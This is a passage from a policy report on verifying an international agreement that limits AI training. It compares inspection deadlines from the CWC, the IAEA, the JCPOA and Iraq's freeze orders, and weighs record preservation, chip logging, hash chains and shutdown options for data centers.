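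If the meter was already installed, the inspectorate would have readings from before the notice and would see the run stop. The stop alone would prove little. Meta reported one interruption every 168 minutes, and at that rate the chance of one within any given ten minutes is 1 − e^(−10/168), or about 6%. The stop would be much harder to explain if the rhythm did not return until the inspectors had left.

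At two 4-byte readings a second, a year of data takes up about 250 megabytes, so the inspectorate could keep its own copy indefinitely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as a backstop. In their data on past treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

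Undeclared sites won't have such a meter, and the power company's billing records wouldn't show the same detail. A typical reading averages over 15 minutes or more, which would smooth out about 900 cycles of a one-second rhythm. The size of the load doesn't single out a site either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the load of 5,000 chips. Recording at the gates from the moment of notice therefore matters most at undeclared sites.

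## Freezing activity and preserving records

Cameras at the gate can't stop an operator from erasing files inside, so an AI agreement would need a duty to preserve records, which the CWC lacks. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state must tell inspectors which records are available but doesn't have to keep them unchanged. The site doesn't have to stop work, and the inspectors' exit monitoring may not unreasonably hamper its normal operation. A state may not use its right to protect secrets to hide a violation, so wiping incriminating logs would probably still break the treaty, but inspectors would have to show what the logs had contained.

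The other regimes add little on freezing activity or preserving records. The Additional Protocol doesn't require a site to stop work when inspectors ask for access. The standard safeguards agreement it supplements requires states to keep their nuclear accounting records for at least five years, but it also requires the IAEA to avoid undue interference with facility operations. The JCPOA allowed up to 24 days to resolve an access dispute and didn't require Iran to leave the suspected site untouched in the meantime. The CTBT doesn't require a general halt either, but it has less need for one because its inspectors look for traces of an explosion that has already happened.

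### The freeze orders imposed on Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed much stricter duties on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In August 1991, the Council demanded in *Resolution 707* (1991) that Iraq immediately stop concealing, moving or destroying anything related to its nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. Iraq also had to halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. According to the text that Klement (1997) quotes, the halt would last until the Council decided that Iraq was in full compliance.

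About six weeks later, inspectors spent four days in a site's parking lot because Iraq would not let them leave with documents they had collected. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, from the UN commission that inspected Iraq, records that the team left with the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement. The president also repeated that the commission alone decided which documents were subject to inspection. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because an operator required to preserve only "relevant" records could decide the incriminating ones were irrelevant.

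In 2002 the Council went further with Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution let inspectors declare an exclusion zone around a site and its access routes, where Iraq had to suspend all ground and air movement so that "nothing is changed in or taken out of a site being inspected". An annexed letter, binding on Iraq, barred it from destroying banned equipment or records except at the inspectors' request and in their presence. At undeclared sites, inspectors gave notice when they arrived, so a freeze could start before Iraq officially knew which site they had chosen.

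The rule on destruction addressed a problem that had troubled inspectors for a decade. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and could not later prove how many. An AI company that quietly deleted a forbidden model to comply with a new agreement would also have difficulty proving it had done so, so a duty to preserve records should also cover evidence of compliance.

A drafter can borrow the wording of these resolutions, but they don't show that a great power would accept such terms. The Council imposed them on a defeated country, and the United States and China could each veto a similar resolution against them.

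### Preservation orders, seals and lost evidence

Criminal investigators use a milder order that a state might accept more easily, because it doesn't presume that anyone is guilty. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention) requires members to let their authorities order whoever holds computer data to keep it intact for up to 90 days while the authorities seek access. A country can allow renewals. The newer UN convention on cybercrime has almost the same wording, and the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces both texts. Ninety days is more than ten times as long as the slowest CWC timetable, in which the inspection ends 204 hours after notice.

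The convention also requires countries to be able to make whoever holds the data keep the order secret. This secrecy could be very useful if a company trained a forbidden AI model on rented chips. Its government could send the cloud provider a confidential preservation order ten days before the inspection notice, and the provider would keep copies of any files the company deleted. The method won't work if the provider warns the company or if the government is itself behind the training.

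Since August 18, 2026, investigators in one EU country have been able to send these orders directly to a service provider's contact point in another. This avoids the usual requests between governments, according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*. Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) says the provider must start preserving the data immediately and keep it for at least 60 days. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* says up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A drafter should avoid this ambiguity by stating when the duty ends if nobody follows up on the order. Investigators can also order a provider to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

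An AI agreement could use similar contact points to send the preservation order straight to the data center, so that it took effect the moment the government was notified. But Bird & Bird points out that the EU rules cover only data already stored when the order arrives. An order to a data center would have to be broader, because some evidence exists only in the chips' working memory until someone saves it.

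European Commission officials may seal a company's rooms and records to preserve evidence during a competition inspection, normally for no more than 72 hours. In 2006, they locked documents in a room at the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON Energie, sealed the door overnight, and found the seal broken in the morning. The Commission fined E.ON Energie €38 million in 2008, and the EU courts rejected the company's appeals. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or removed a document, because breaking the seal was an offense in itself.

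That rule would suit an AI agreement, since inspectors can rarely prove what an operator erased. Seals would protect less than they did in Munich, where nobody could change the papers without opening the door, because an engineer at head office can wipe a drive in a sealed rack over the network. Inspectors would therefore have to cut off remote administration as well as seal the racks. Sealing on a large scale is feasible. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities.

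In American federal courts, a party that expects a civil lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if it fails to do so and the records can't be restored or replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can impose the harshest sanctions, such as assuming that the lost records were unfavorable or deciding the case against the party that lost them, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

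An AI inspectorate would struggle to prove that an operator destroyed records on purpose, because drives fail and software deletes old files automatically. The agreement could instead let inspectors draw an adverse conclusion whenever a record on an agreed list is missing and the operator can't show an innocent cause. Shavit takes a similar view of operators who refuse the checks he proposes, comparing them to companies that refuse a financial audit. Between states, though, no court would impose a penalty, so the agreement would also have to specify the consequences of such a finding.

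### Keep running, hold or switch off

"Freeze the site" could mean at least three different orders at a data center. The costs in the table are for 100,000 chips at an assumed value of $2 per chip-hour.

| Order | What survives | What is lost | Cost to a lawful operator | How inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running unchanged | Stored files, new logs, the job's power pattern | Earlier contents of chip memory, which training overwrites | Extra storage, postponed upgrades | Compare with readings from before the order |
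| Stop and hold state | Stored files and chip memory | The power pattern from that point on | $4.8 million a day, plus interrupted services | Low, steady power use and unchanged memory |
| Power off | Stored files, if someone still has the keys | Chip memory, including any keys held only there | The same, plus the work of restarting | No current at the racks, seals on the switches |

An order to keep running burdens an honest company the least. The company would mainly have to suspend automatic deletion of old checkpoints. Saving the 16-terabyte training state every half hour produces 768 terabytes a day. Keeping all of it for 90 days would take about 3,500 drives of 20 terabytes each, which would cost little compared with 100,000 AI chips. Keeping one checkpoint a day would take only 72 drives.

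The order would have to define "unchanged" carefully. At the rate Meta reported for about 16,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted roughly every 27 minutes if interruptions rose in proportion. The order would have to permit repairs but require the operator to record each one and keep the parts it removed. A cloud company also can't stop customers from starting and ending jobs, so an order to a cloud company should forbid deletion and require a log of every change.

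Keeping customers' data also reduces their privacy. In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright lawsuits. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Inspectors looking for a training run have little need for users' conversations, so a drafter could exempt them from the preservation requirement.

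The more serious drawback is that a forbidden run could continue. If inspectors took 120 hours to get in, as the CWC allows, a 60-day run would complete another 8% of its training. The order is also hard to enforce without earlier measurements, because an operator could switch to harmless work in the first few minutes and keep that running unchanged until the inspectors arrived.

Stopping and holding the state preserves more. The operator suspends the job but leaves the chips powered, so their memory still contains the model's weights and the data they were processing. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 100,000 chips hold 8,000 terabytes. A power failure would destroy this data, so leaving it in memory for days would be risky. A server with eight chips and drives that can store 5 gigabytes a second could copy its share to those drives in about two minutes. Operators would have to rehearse this, since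 training software often treats a chip that stops responding as broken and abandons the job.

An operator told to preserve what is in memory could load a harmless model first and preserve that instead. Shavit identifies the same weakness in a scheme where a central server requests snapshots, because the operator could swap the weights before passing the signal on. The command would therefore have to reach software in the chips without the operator being able to delay it.

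Freezing activity also stops lawful work. At $4.8 million a day, a freeze would cost nearly $17 million over an 84-hour inspection, and about $41 million over the full 204 hours the CWC timetable allows from notice to the end of the inspection. If the site also runs models that answer users' questions, hospitals and other customers could lose a service they depend on. Drafters could limit the freeze to the racks under suspicion and require compensation for the operator if inspectors find nothing. Lawful operators would care even more about how often a freeze could happen.

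An order to power off is the easiest to verify, because a chip without electricity can't compute, but it is the worst for preserving evidence. The contents of memory are lost, and any drive whose encryption key was only in memory becomes unreadable. An operator with something to hide might therefore welcome the order. Anyone who wants the evidence should require a copy of the memory and the keys before the power goes off.

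### Emergency shutdown

Switching chips off makes more sense when the aim is to stop a dangerous run immediately. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires operators to power down AI hardware whenever the available methods can't give enough assurance that nobody is using it for a forbidden purpose. This requirement applies whether or not anyone has made an accusation. Inspectors or approved instruments must then continually verify that the hardware stays off.

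The draft also lists remote deactivation among the methods its governing bodies could adopt. A mechanism on or attached to each chip would let the Executive Council disable the chip if compliance couldn't be verified. The shutdown would take seconds at a site that inspectors need a day to reach. But if the Council decided by consensus, as it does on challenge inspections, the United States and China could each block the shutdown of their own chips.

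No one has yet built a remote switch for shutting down AI chips that would withstand a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good security would take two to five years to develop for chips held by a state that would face major consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that existing chips could be retrofitted in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. A remote switch would also attract hackers, and a government might fear that a rival would use it to disable hospitals or defenses during a crisis. Until someone solves these problems, a shutdown would depend on people at the site opening the circuit breakers.

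The draft requires states to preserve hardware at all times. They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. They may not destroy chips without oversight, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the agreement's technical body arranges certification of its destruction. An operator who trucked chips away during a challenge inspection would therefore break the agreement even if nobody could prove what the chips had computed. During the 24 hours before access, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it, but neither these checks nor the chip rules prevent anyone from erasing files over the network.

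### Chip logs and training transcripts

A freeze order can preserve only what still exists when it arrives, so the most useful records are those the operator had made and could no longer change before anyone was suspicious. The chip snapshots Shavit proposes would be such records. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly halts the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the copy. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only this software can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server the inspectors trust, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

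The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could put false weights in memory just before each snapshot. If a chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*fT*). At an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip that worked on a forbidden run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding evidence, compared with 39% if it worked on the run for five days.

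Suppose again that 10,000 of 100,000 chips took part. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one snapshot, inspectors would need to check 47 chips after a 30-day run and 115 after a five-day run. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Operators who don't want foreigners in the building could remove the storage drives and send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

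Inspectors can learn almost nothing from one chip's hash alone. The operator has to produce the matching weights and the training transcript, which records the run's settings (including the seed for its random choices) and the order of the training data. If retraining from the transcript leads to the weights in the snapshot, inspectors know how the run was conducted and can check whether it followed the rules. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could forge a transcript that fits, but treats this as an open technical problem.

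Repeating an entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only short segments. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than two days to repeat thirty minutes of training on 100,000 chips (50,000 chip-hours), so an 84-hour inspection would have time for only one such segment. On the operator's own cluster, inspectors could repeat 24 segments in 12 hours. If the operator had falsified 10% of the segments, inspectors would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. But the operator could tamper with its own machines, and small hardware differences may keep even an honest rerun from matching exactly.

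Scher and Thiergart would prefer a data center that all sides trust not to leak secrets, but they say this would be hard to achieve. They also describe attaching to each AI chip a secure processor that could save snapshots and compare them with the declared work. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Destroying a chip would also destroy some of the evidence, so hashes of the snapshots should also be sent to an outside server.

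AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these jobs from AI training. He concludes that some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now, so the guarantee would cover only the rest. An operator might also install the logging software shortly before an inspection, so each chip would have to prove before then that the software was already running. If the manufacturer colluded with the operator, the software might contain a hidden way to turn logging off.

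### How a deposited hash exposes a change

The daily deposits suggested earlier for checkpoints and logs don't depend on new chips. The depositary could be the inspectorate or an institution in a third country. Linking each deposit to the one before would work like this:

1. On day 10 of a run, the operator computes a hash of that day's checkpoints and logs. It sends the hash to the depositary, which records the time of receipt. The files stay at the data center.
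2. On day 11, the operator hashes the new files together with the hash from day 10. Every later hash therefore depends on all the earlier ones.
3. On day 40, an inspection notice arrives. The operator edits one line of the log from day 10 to hide a forbidden job.
4. On day 41, inspectors ask for the files from day 10 and compute the hash themselves. It doesn't match the deposited one, so they know that someone changed the files after day 10.

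With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Step 2 links each hash to the one before it, *h*ₜ = H(*file*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), so even if the depositary lost every hash except the newest, inspectors could still detect the edit by recomputing the chain from the operator's files. The deposits take up very little space, since a 60-day run with a checkpoint every half hour produces 2,880 checkpoints, and one hash for each would total about 92 kilobytes.

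The hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, so the company can keep its model secret until an inspection, but nobody can check the contents when the operator deposits the hash. A matching hash proves that the file existed by the time of the deposit and hasn't changed since. Inspectors still need chip snapshots, reruns or a power meter to catch invented or missing records.

An operator could deposit the hash of an encrypted checkpoint and later destroy the key. The file would still match its hash, but nobody could read it. The agreement should require operators to place a copy of each key with someone else, perhaps split between two institutions so that neither could read the files alone. Inspectors should also try to read a few old files on routine visits, because an operator can explain an unreadable backup much more easily before it has been accused of anything.

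### Records that AI developers must already keep

Some AI companies must keep records under laws unrelated to arms control. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training process and data, and state the amount of computation used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply since August 2026. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice keep the documentation for ten years after releasing a model.

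California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest companies must also publish their safety framework. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law's compute threshold is 100 times the training limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, so a training run could violate that agreement without being covered by the law.

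These laws require documents about models, but neither requires a company to keep every checkpoint, save chip logs or deposit hashes with an outsider. The EU law also exempts models developed solely for military or national security purposes, and research models that a company hasn't released. A secret state project would probably fall under both exemptions. For commercial models, inspectors could still check the EU documentation against, for example, the power company's bills. If a company reported a 60-day run on 100,000 chips, the run should have used roughly 288 gigawatt-hours on the assumptions made earlier.

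## Setting the deadline for entry when the state objects

Inspectors can check preserved records only if the state lets them in. If a treaty requires 24 hours' notice but sets no deadline for resolving objections, the state can delay entry for as long as it keeps objecting, which gives the operator extra time.

### The JCPOA's 24 days

The JCPOA limited the time for such arguments. The procedure is in section Q of its first annex, which the UN Security Council (2016) published with Resolution 2231. It covered only places that Iran had not declared. At the Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran had declared, inspectors could ask for access every day. At an undeclared place, the procedure had these steps:

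1. The IAEA told Iran why it was concerned about the place and asked for an explanation. This step had no time limit.
2. If the explanation didn't resolve the concern, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing. The 24 days ran from this request.
3. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern, and the two sides had until day 14 to agree on arrangements.
4. If they failed, the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's eight members, had until day 21 to advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern. It could decide by consensus or by five votes.
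5. Iran had three more days, until day 24, to carry out those means.

The first letter would normally have told Iran which place the IAEA suspected. If the two sides had then spent 30 days exchanging questions and answers, Iran would have had 54 days' warning. Only the IAEA could start the process, as INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out, so a government with its own intelligence had to persuade the agency first.

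Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on an alternative, but the text set no limit for carrying it out. If they had agreed on day 10 to a substitute that took a month and failed to resolve the IAEA's concerns, the Joint Commission would not have taken up the case until around day 40. The "necessary means" also didn't have to include entry, so Iran could in principle have met the deadline without opening the site.

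The eight members were the seven countries in the deal and the European Union. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision without a Western vote. To outvote those three, the other five all had to agree. Only four of the five remained after the United States left, so they would have needed a vote from Iran, China or Russia if the threshold stayed at five. An AI agreement should specify how its voting rule changes when a member leaves.

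Supporters and critics of the deal disagreed about whether 24 days was too long. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, argued that no other international instrument gave the IAEA a similar way to force entry, and that defying a Joint Commission decision would clearly violate the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, objected that the outline announced in April 2015 had simply required Iran to grant access to suspicious sites. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* pointed out that the questions beforehand had no time limit and that further rounds of dispute resolution could follow. The critics were right that the total could exceed 24 days, but most other IAEA access disputes have no deadline.

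Whether 24 days is too long also depends on the kind of evidence inspectors are looking for. It was tolerable for uranium particles, which had survived months of building work at Kalaye Electric. But section T of the same annex also barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosive devices with computer models, and a prepared operator could have erased such a model in seconds. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would have the same problem. Even for hardware, 24 days is nearly three times the time the slower removal crews would need to clear a 100,000-chip site.

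### The procedure's status in late 2026

Section Q lapsed with the deal, but the dispute over the older UN sanctions continues. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council extension of the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and can't work. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

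*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has still not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. By the board's meeting in November 2026, the delay had lasted about 17 months, more than 20 times the JCPOA's limit. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says inspections can't restart while the United States threatens to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. A war differs from an ordinary access dispute, and the IAEA itself has called the situation unprecedented. But an AI agreement would also need to specify what happens to its deadlines during a conflict, because a state could otherwise cite any military threat as a reason to suspend them.

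### Notice without a deadline

The Additional Protocol sets a notice period but no deadline for a state to provide the access that inspectors request. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, considers this one of the protocol's most important weaknesses and illustrates it with Iran's conduct in 2002 and 2003.

| Site | IAEA asked | Inspectors entered | Meanwhile |
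|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | September 2002 | Late February 2003 | Iran postponed a visit planned for October |
| Kalaye Electric | February 2003 | Part of the site in March, full access in May | Iran said it had no keys to one building, and altered the premises before allowing samples in August |
| Lashkar Ab'ad | July 2003 | August 2003 | Iran had already removed laser enrichment equipment, and allowed samples only in October |

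Iran had not yet signed its Additional Protocol, so it wasn't breaking the protocol's rules in these cases, but they show what a state can do when there is no deadline for ending a dispute over access. The IAEA first mentioned Lashkar Ab'ad to Iran in May 2003, and Iran dismantled the equipment there that month.

The protocol also limits what inspectors can do once they enter an undeclared place. According to Goldschmidt, they must first take environmental samples, and they may look around or use measuring devices only if the results leave the question open. Analyzing the samples takes months. The IAEA therefore asked for a voluntary "visit" to Parchin, an Iranian military site, instead of using the protocol. Iran let the agency choose one of four areas there, and the agency selected five buildings within that area. If an AI agreement copied the sampling rule, inspectors at an undeclared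 data center could count its chips only if environmental samples had left the question open.

If a state refuses access, the IAEA's director general can call for a special inspection, which may need the approval of the agency's 35-country Board of Governors, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Inspectors can also report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the board. If the board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to the Security Council. The agency's statute sets no deadline for the board's report. In Iran's case, the board found non-compliance on 24 September 2005 and 133 days later asked the director general to report it to the Council. The Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, almost 15 months after the finding.

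Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council agree on the consequences in advance. Once the IAEA found a state in non-compliance, the Council would automatically require access within 24 hours. The director general would report on the state's cooperation within 60 days. If the state still refused, it would have to suspend sensitive nuclear work, and if it continued, other countries would have to stop all military cooperation with it. He wants to keep violators from hoping that a friendly power will veto any penalty. The idea would suit AI inspections, but China and the United States would have to give up the protection of their vetoes in advance.

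### Access inside the perimeter

The CWC's 108-hour deadline for letting inspectors inside the perimeter does not determine which areas they can enter once there. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional law. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to resolve the concern. For example, it can lift part of a cover to show that the object underneath is unrelated to the concern, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods where possible and ignore information that is clearly irrelevant.

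The two sides negotiate access to each place, and these talks have no separate deadline. The inspection's 84 hours keep running during the talks, so a 12-hour dispute over one place uses up a seventh of the inspection.

Under the CWC, it isn't clear whose position prevails if the state and the inspection team can't agree. The state has a right to protect sensitive installations, but the experts at Tucker's workshop thought it could use a protective technique only with the team's consent. In practice, the state decides whether inspectors get in. The Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons. But Article 7 bars arrangements that would prevent the work the IAEA needs to do to give credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear activities. An AI agreement should include a similar condition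 and a short deadline for resolving each dispute. Inspectors could seal a contested room and cut its outside connections until the two sides agree.

A state can limit access through random selection, asking inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms. In the workshop's hypothetical case, inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, which gave them a one-in-three chance of entering any particular room. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the hosts refused to open it because it had not been selected. Tucker's experts thought random selection worked best for places that look alike and have the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several of the experts would have let the team walk through the whole laboratory before choosing.

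Random selection could work well in a data center because the racks look alike. Suppose a state says that 1,389 racks hold only storage drives, but 70 of them contain AI chips. Inspectors who open 57 racks chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 70. At five minutes per rack, two inspectors could finish in less than two and a half hours. They would need to be free to choose any rack, including those in rooms the state considers sensitive. The method would be much less useful for detecting a forbidden training run on permitted chips.

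### Covered racks and blank screens

At a data center, the CWC's measures for protecting secrets would leave inspectors with the following:

| Permitted measure | What inspectors could still learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covering racks | Number and size of the racks, a rough upper limit on the number of chips | Chip types, serial numbers, cabling |
| Logging off computers | Whether equipment is switched on | Current jobs, logs, checkpoints, links to other sites |
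| Turning off displays | Heat and noise | Power readings, network activity |
| Opening only some rooms, chosen at random | Whatever is visible in those rooms | Everything in the others |
| Admitting a single inspector | That person's count and description | Checks by other specialists |

If the agreement bans undeclared clusters, inspectors could still learn something useful when the racks are covered. A hall with 1,389 racks, liquid cooling and a 200-megawatt power supply is very unlikely to be an ordinary office's computer room, so the state would have to show that the racks contained something permitted.

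If the agreement limits training runs, the same visit would reveal almost nothing. Logging off a terminal doesn't stop the chips, so a forbidden run could continue while inspectors were in the room. The operator would still have to offer inspectors another way to resolve the concern, but it could choose a weak one, such as a written summary of its jobs.

A better alternative would be for the operator to stay logged in and run agreed searches while inspectors watched. The operator could also use a program that reads the logs and reports only whether a run exceeded the limit. According to Tucker, chemical inspectors already protect commercial secrets with similar "blinding" software, which at its strictest setting shows only whether a sample contains a banned chemical. The chemist can't tell how well the sample matches the reference data, or even whether the machine is working. The software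 also misses any weapon chemical that isn't on the treaty's lists. A yes-or-no program for training logs would have similar weaknesses, so inspectors should first test it on sample logs for which they know the right answer. This test would catch a broken program, but inspectors would still need hashes or power readings to detect false logs.

A drafter could also list what the operator may never cover or switch off. The list should include chip serial numbers, network ports, power meters and the job scheduler's record of chip use. The operator could still hide customers' files, source code and the contents of model weights unless inspectors had a specific reason to check them.

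### Lessons from practice inspections

Britain's trial inspections were mainly about protecting secrets, so they are better evidence that a host can open sensitive buildings than that inspectors would catch a violator. Hosts learned to avoid seeming too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt led. The inspectors also learned to check production records and invoices, which can reveal contradictions that a tour does not.

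Other trials exposed practical weaknesses. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, so they understood only about 75% of what they heard. Hosts at American military sites tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible. Some of the best briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections.

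The workshop's fictional case shows how a host could use up the inspectors' time. The managers sent almost all the workers home, supposedly to give inspectors more freedom, and nobody could find the keys to several buildings. On the third day, officials restricted access to the laboratory. On the last day, they refused to allow samples from suspicious drums. Sample analysis can take up to 48 hours, so inspectors could not have counted on finishing it before they had to leave. These timings come from a script, so anyone planning an AI inspectorate should run trials and record how long each access dispute actually takes.

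An AI agreement should require the people who administer a data center's cluster to stay available throughout the inspection, because inspectors may need their passwords. It would also need inspectors with different skills from the OPCW's. At the time of the workshop, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed. The host could also limit their access to computer records.

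### Search warrants

A private owner may object even if its government wants to cooperate. In the United States, if an owner refuses to admit a CWC challenge team, the government must get a criminal search warrant that specifies the place and the purpose. If several owners of a site refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. Tucker reports that most other countries' laws don't require a warrant from a magistrate.

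The US Constitution requires a warrant to be based on probable cause, supported by a sworn statement. A CWC request can rest on much weaker evidence, and the accusing state doesn't have to reveal its sources. Another country could therefore make a valid request but give American officials too little evidence to get a warrant.

The CWC doesn't extend its deadline while a court considers whether to allow entry. At an undeclared site, officials would have the 120 hours described earlier. Suppose a data center's building, servers and network belong to three companies, and each requires a separate warrant that takes 48 hours. If officials apply for all three at once, they have three days to spare. If they apply for one after another, they need 144 hours and miss the deadline by a day. Under a 24-hour entry deadline, even the first warrant would arrive too late.

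If the judge refuses entry, the state can say it has given as much access as its constitution allows, but it must then offer the inspectors another way to resolve the concern. Foreign inspectors would struggle to tell whether the ruling was independent or made to suit the state.

Under US law (22 USC 8122), IAEA complementary access also may not extend to research data or personnel data unless the Additional Protocol requires it. If the same limit applied to AI inspections, a company could argue that its training logs are research data, and the payroll that inspectors need to identify missing engineers would count as personnel data. The government's written notice to the owner must also explain why the IAEA chose the location, which could tell an operator what to hide. A law implementing an AI agreement would need to explicitly give inspectors access to the relevant records and allow a more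 general notice.

The government needs a warrant only if the owner refuses entry, so an AI agreement could require companies to consent in advance as a condition of operating a large cluster. Officials would then not have to ask permission on the day of the inspection, when asking would warn the operator. Courts might still limit how much of its right to refuse a company can be made to waive. The operator of an undeclared cluster would not have consented, so the government would still need a judge on call at night and on weekends.

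## Testing the timetables on a data center

A two-day wait for a warrant would severely disrupt some inspection timetables and barely affect others. To compare them fairly, a drafter has to measure each from when the inspected state learns which site is under suspicion to when inspectors can go inside.

### One scale for all the clocks

| Procedure | Hours from disclosure to entry | Kind of limit | Racks left at a 100,000-chip site (of 1,389) | Racks left at a 5,000-chip site (of 70) |
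|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, inspectors already on the site | 2 | Minimum | 1,339 | 20 |
| IAEA, anywhere else | 24 | Minimum | 789 | 0 |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | 24 | Maximum, from the Council's call | 789 | 0 |
| CWC, most declared facilities | 39 | Maximum, with 12 hours' notice | 414 | 0 |
| CWC, undeclared sites | 120 | Maximum, with 12 hours' notice | 0 | 0 |
| CTBT (not in force) | 210 | Maximum | 0 | 0 |
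| JCPOA (expired) | 576 | Maximum, from the access request | 0 | 0 |

The rack counts assume that the faster removal crews described earlier clear 25 racks an hour and that nobody watches the gates. Gate checks would improve the CWC's results. Its inspectors must reach an undeclared site by hour 48, and if they stopped every truck from then on, they would find about 189 racks still there.

The IAEA's figures overstate how quickly inspectors can get in, because a state that objects faces no deadline for admitting them. The JCPOA's 576 hours exclude the time spent on questions before the access request, and those questions would usually have revealed which site inspectors suspected.

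### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement on superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) in November 2025. Article X sets a deadline for entry of 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection, and grants powers to watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

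These powers go further than the CWC's, but searchers can't use them until they reach the site. In the fast case described earlier, a team from The Hague needed 23 hours to arrive, so the first searchers would have to come from somewhere closer, perhaps the accuser's embassy. If they took five hours, the crews could already have emptied a 5,000-chip site. Article X doesn't specify how the officials get to the site or whether the host has to help them.

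The 24 hours also exclude the time the Council takes to decide, for which the article sets no deadline. Since the United States and China both sit on the Council, either would learn of a request against it before the 24 hours began. If the Council took two days to decide, the host would have 72 hours' warning, and nobody would have the right to search its trucks for the first 48. The faster crews could remove 1,200 racks in that time. A drafter could give the Council only a few hours to decide and require video at the gates from the moment a request arrives.

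The November 2025 paper requires the Council to approve each inspection by consensus. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier web version offered as an illustrative example, has the same 24-hour deadline but requires only a majority. In a Council of two, both rules require two votes, so the change matters only once the Council grows. If the Council had five members including China, any three could send inspectors to China under the earlier version, but China alone could block them under the later one. A great power would probably be more willing to sign a treaty with the consensus rule, but that rule is much weaker against a great power that cheats.

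Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Limits like this tend to be political compromises. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspections.

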